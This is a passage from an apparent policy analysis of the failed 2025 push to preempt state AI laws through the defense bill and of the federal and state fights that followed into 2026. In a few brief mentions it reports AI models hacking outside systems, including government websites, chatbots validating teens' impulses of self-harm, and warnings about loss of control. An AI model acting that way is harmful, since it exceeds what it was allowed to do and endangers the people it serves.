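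This was true in theory, but Democrats would have had to block the whole defense bill, and the Senate never tested how many were willing to do that.

Warren and Markey shared Hawley's concerns about children and deepfakes. They also wanted states free to slow the rise in electricity prices, deal with the environmental effects of data centers, prevent algorithmic discrimination and protect workers from dangerous AI tools. Republicans who agreed with Trump about "Woke AI" were unlikely to defend state rules on algorithmic discrimination. But members of the coalition could agree that Congress should leave state laws alone without agreeing on which laws were good.

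In the House, a supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose any preemption language in the NDAA. The caucus cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, and teen suicides in which AI had validated impulses of self-harm. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, said at a hearing on the risks of chatbots that there was no reason to stop the states "when Congress has not yet passed a similar law," according to Common Dreams (2025). The committee's Republican majority had organized the hearing, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts asked how Republicans could hold it while their leaders were trying to ban state regulation. "Let's just say in public what you are pushing in private," she told them.

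Jack Reed of Rhode Island was in a better position to stop the plan because he was the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which was negotiating the final bill. The Washington Examiner reported that he dismissed the measure as a giveaway to Big Tech. Like Hawley, he thought the states had to lead for now because Congress had not passed suitable legislation.

More than 280 state lawmakers, some of them Republicans, also opposed the plan in a letter, according to MeriTalk. They wrote on November 24 that a blanket ban would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses", according to another article from The Hill on Spiegelstuff. They said the ban would nullify measures on consumer transparency, government procurement and patient protection, which are less dramatic than Hawley's examples but closer to what many state AI laws do. They offered to work with Congress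 on a national policy, but pointed out that Congress had gone years without passing comprehensive laws on privacy or the harms of social media.

Thirty-six state attorneys general also opposed the plan. In an earlier letter against the summer moratorium, attorneys general had listed laws at stake, including rules on algorithms that set rents, AI spam calls and deepfakes that mislead voters. The California Attorney General (2025) argued in a separate letter on November 21 that regulation and innovation can coexist, since California has 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies. That figure is limited evidence, because most of those companies were in California before it passed its main AI laws.

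These officials' opposition was predictable because they were defending their own authority, but they also knew their states' laws and would have had to stop enforcing them. The Republicans among them helped Hawley's case most because they made it harder to present the dispute as one between Washington and California.

### The poll

Opponents could also cite a YouGov poll, reported by the Institute for Family Studies, in which 57 percent of voters opposed the plan, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure. YouGov asked voters for their view of Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence." Trump voters opposed it by 43 percent to 25, with 32 percent unsure, and Harris voters opposed it by 70 percent to 14.

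The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that favors more protection for families from technology, was itself involved in the fight. One of its senior fellows, Michael Toscano, was a prominent critic of Trump's AI policy. In *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), the institute urged policymakers to stop pursuing measures that voters had rejected. The release did not give the sample size and offered the full methodology only on request. The institute also exaggerated a finding by announcing "majorities across parties", since 43 percent of Trump voters is only a plurality.

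The question's wording probably helped the opponents. It mentioned neither a national standard nor China, and it described the plan as inserted into a military bill. A voter could have objected to the procedure, or to blocking regulation without offering a replacement. But the defense bill may not have mattered much. In June the Institute for Family Studies had polled 763 voters about the summer moratorium and found 55 percent opposed and 18 percent in favor (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*).

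The poll is decent evidence that simply banning state AI laws was unpopular, and that Trump's endorsement had not quickly won over his own voters. It doesn't show how they would have felt about a federal law that protected children while overriding state laws. A third of Trump voters were unsure, so either side could still hope to persuade them.

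## The plan's removal and the fight over state AI laws since

### How the plan failed

By the start of December, Mike Rogers, who was negotiating the defense bill for the House, expected the final text to leave out preemption. "It's kind of lost its momentum. It doesn't have enough support," he told Politico, as Adams reported. John Thune was more guarded, calling the measure "controversial" and saying that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The article described the measure as one of the last disputes holding up the bill.

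On December 2, Scalise gave up on adding the measure to the defense bill, though he said Republicans were still looking for another place for it. Hawley responded that it should stay out. Five days later, congressional leaders released the bill's text without it. The House passed the bill 312 to 112 on December 10, and the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on December 17. Trump signed it the next day, the second time in six months that he had signed a major bill without the AI provision his White House wanted.

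Rogers blamed a lack of support, but it is less clear whose support mattered most. Democrats could have filibustered the defense bill, as Warren and Markey proposed. Judging by the final vote, 18 of the bill's 77 supporters would have had to turn against it to keep it below the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, which was possible if Democrats held together.

House leaders had a similar problem. At least 90 Democrats must have voted for the final bill, since Republicans held only about 220 seats. If preemption had led those Democrats to vote no, Republicans would have had to pass the bill almost alone. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that they did this in July 2026 with the House version of the next year's bill, but only by 216 to 212. If two Republicans had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. In 2025, Marjorie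 Taylor Greene and other House Republicans had already objected to preemption.

The plan never got to those votes because the "four corners" custom that Rogers had cited gave Cantwell something close to a veto. Party leaders can override the custom, but according to Jeffries, the proposal had not reached them. The custom was therefore the most direct obstacle, and the leaders had little reason to override it when the plan might not have had the votes to pass.

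The plan also suffered because it had no agreed text, largely as a result of the same disagreement. The Washington Examiner reported that resistance in Congress centered on states' rights and a feeling that a national framework should come first. Nobody had a framework ready, so better drafting could not have satisfied those who wanted one.

### The executive order

On December 11, before the Senate had voted on the defense bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, a version of which had been circulating since November. The order relied mainly on lawsuits and money, because a president cannot repeal a state law.

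The order called for an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law, but a state can usually keep enforcing its law until a judge agrees. The second argument is weak while Congress has passed so little on AI, because a state law has few federal rules to conflict with. A preemption statute would have solved that problem for the administration.

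The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states pay to build broadband networks. The November draft had contained the same threat. States were due to have about $21 billion left, half of the program, because of the administration's push to cut costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Withholding leftover money is simpler than taking back committed money, which Cantwell had read Cruz's summer text as allowing.

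It is unclear whether the condition is legal. Congress created BEAD, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a similar condition from the tax bill. A state could argue that the president may not impose by order what Congress declined to enact. The administration could reply that the law gives the Commerce Department some discretion over the leftover money.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation. Butler is right about the president's formal power, but the threat of losing money or being sued can change what states do without a court ruling. In Missouri, Hawley's state, an AI bill stalled over concern about broadband money.

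Colorado went further and rewrote its 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits probably contributed to the rewrite, but the state also had doubts of its own, since its legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump signed the order.

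The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, tried a third approach in July. It voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Under implied preemption, a federal law can override a state law without an explicit provision if a court finds that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, but it shows companies which arguments the agency supports and may encourage them to sue.

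The order made one concession to critics like Hawley. It told White House advisers to recommend a federal AI law that would not preempt state laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. In November 2025, opponents of the NDAA plan had seen no such exception in writing. But the order applied this exception only to the recommendation for Congress, not to the litigation task force.

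### New preemption bills in Congress

The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." The framework was a list of requests rather than a bill, so Congress still had to agree on what the standard would contain.

On June 4, two House members released a draft bill with a full public text, which the NDAA plan had lacked. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the 2025 ban, wrote it with Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had criticized the NDAA plan in November. The 269-page Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

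In return, the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This was much narrower than the 2025 House ban, which would have lasted ten years and covered the use of AI as well as its development. A state law on how employers use hiring software, for example, would have had a better chance of surviving under the draft. The draft would also have imposed federal duties on AI companies, which the 2025 ban would not.

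That was not enough for House Democrats, who rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Once there was a text, critics could object more specifically than they could to the NDAA plan, arguing that the federal protections were too weak to justify giving up the state ones.

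Obernolte tried again on July 23, when he and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was among the original cosponsors. The bill would regulate developers of the most advanced models according to their size and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

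Its preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The clause would therefore not override most of the laws Hawley talked about in December 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with the three areas, so the clause targets the kind of state law that worried Sacks and Scalise.

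Trahan proposed weakening the clause in her explanation of the bill, published on November 19, 2026. It calls for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the bill was being rewritten in this direction. Democrats had won the House in the midterm elections and would take control in January, which put Trahan in a stronger position than when she and Obernolte wrote the June draft.

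A floor would give companies little of the relief they wanted from preemption, and it could also be hard to apply. If one law requires more audits and another requires faster accident reports, someone has to decide which is more protective, and companies and states would probably take that question to court.

### Hawley's federal bills

In 2026, Hawley promoted federal rules of his own. The GUARD Act, which he and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or therapy) for minors. As introduced, the bill would require companies to verify users' ages and have chatbots disclose, at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes afterward, that they are not human. It would also create fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

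The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, a good sign of support in both parties. The House passed its own package of digital safety bills, which several senators dismissed as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. Hawley's bill therefore has to compete with other measures on the same subject for time and votes.

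The GUARD Act covers chatbots, so it would not affect state laws on hiring software or frontier models. Its effect on state chatbot laws would depend on the final wording. A state ban on companion bots for minors could easily coexist with a federal one, but a company might claim that a state's different rules for age checks or disclosures conflict with the federal rules. Hawley could avoid that dispute by having the bill explicitly allow states to set stricter rules.

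His other main bill with Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, covers the most advanced AI systems. It would have the Department of Energy test them for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control over a system, a foreign adversary turning it into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labor market, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). As introduced in September 2025, the bill would bar companies from deploying such a system unless they take part in the testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

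A testing program does not by itself stop a state from regulating the same companies. California could keep requiring them to publish safety plans while the Energy Department ran its tests. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 proposal for voluntary testing, the bill would require testing and would not offer companies relief from state laws in return.

Events in the summer of 2026 helped their case. AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten human survival. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on their testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

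Republican leaders were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". On September 29, he and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump described as "morally binding", but Hawley wanted obligations that a court could enforce.

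The next day Hawley led a Senate hearing on AI hacking and argued that AI agents are products and that makers who build them recklessly should be held responsible. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under Hawley's plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

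Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also testified at the hearing that people could already use state tort law, which lets victims sue for harm, to hold AI companies accountable. Judges have adapted tort law to new technologies for centuries. He also noted that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when software carried out the attack. A broad preemption law could weaken the state lawsuits Ohm described unless it explicitly protected them, so Hawley's interest in liability gave him another reason to care how Congress wrote any preemption clause.

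Most of the other Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, including Rick Scott of Florida, who had said in the summer of 2025 that states should be free to innovate. A Republican could evidently oppose a ban on state AI laws without supporting federal ones, and Hawley needed Democrats such as Blumenthal and Murphy to make his bills bipartisan.

After the Republicans' losses in the November elections, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass legislation in the six weeks before they gave up their majority, and called for a temporary national halt to data center construction, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The halt would go further than the GRID Act, a bill he and Blumenthal had introduced in February to make data centers provide their own power so that households would not pay for it.

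The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem with electricity costs, but that a nationwide halt was "a blunt and economically costly response". The halt would also apply in states that wanted data centers, which would fit poorly with Hawley's praise for states as laboratories.

### The next defense bill

In July 2026, Hawley got his STOP CSAM Act into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The act would let victims of child sexual abuse sue technology companies that promote or host images of the abuse. Like AI preemption, it is unrelated to military policy, so Hawley evidently had no general objection to adding unrelated measures to the NDAA. He had mainly attacked the 2025 plan for its effect on state laws, whereas Bannon and DeSantis also attacked how its backers were trying to pass it.

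Hawley could still object to some of these unrelated additions, called riders, without contradicting himself. Senators could read the STOP CSAM Act before deciding whether to add it, but in 2025 no text of the preemption proposal was public. His own use of the defense bill makes it harder for him to argue that technology policy should never be passed through it.

Other AI measures also got into the 2027 bill. Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Businesses had many requests too. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, singled out provisions it supported. These included a pilot program for data centers in orbit and an extension of a cybersecurity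 law, but not preemption of state AI laws.

By December 4, 2026, the AI measures that congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to add to the defense bill were three export-control bills on chips, with the final text expected within days. Among other things, the three bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Hawley had argued that such limits were a better way to compete with China than overriding state laws.

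The chip bills also got through the consent process that had blocked preemption. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. A year earlier, supporters of preemption had needed Cantwell's approval.
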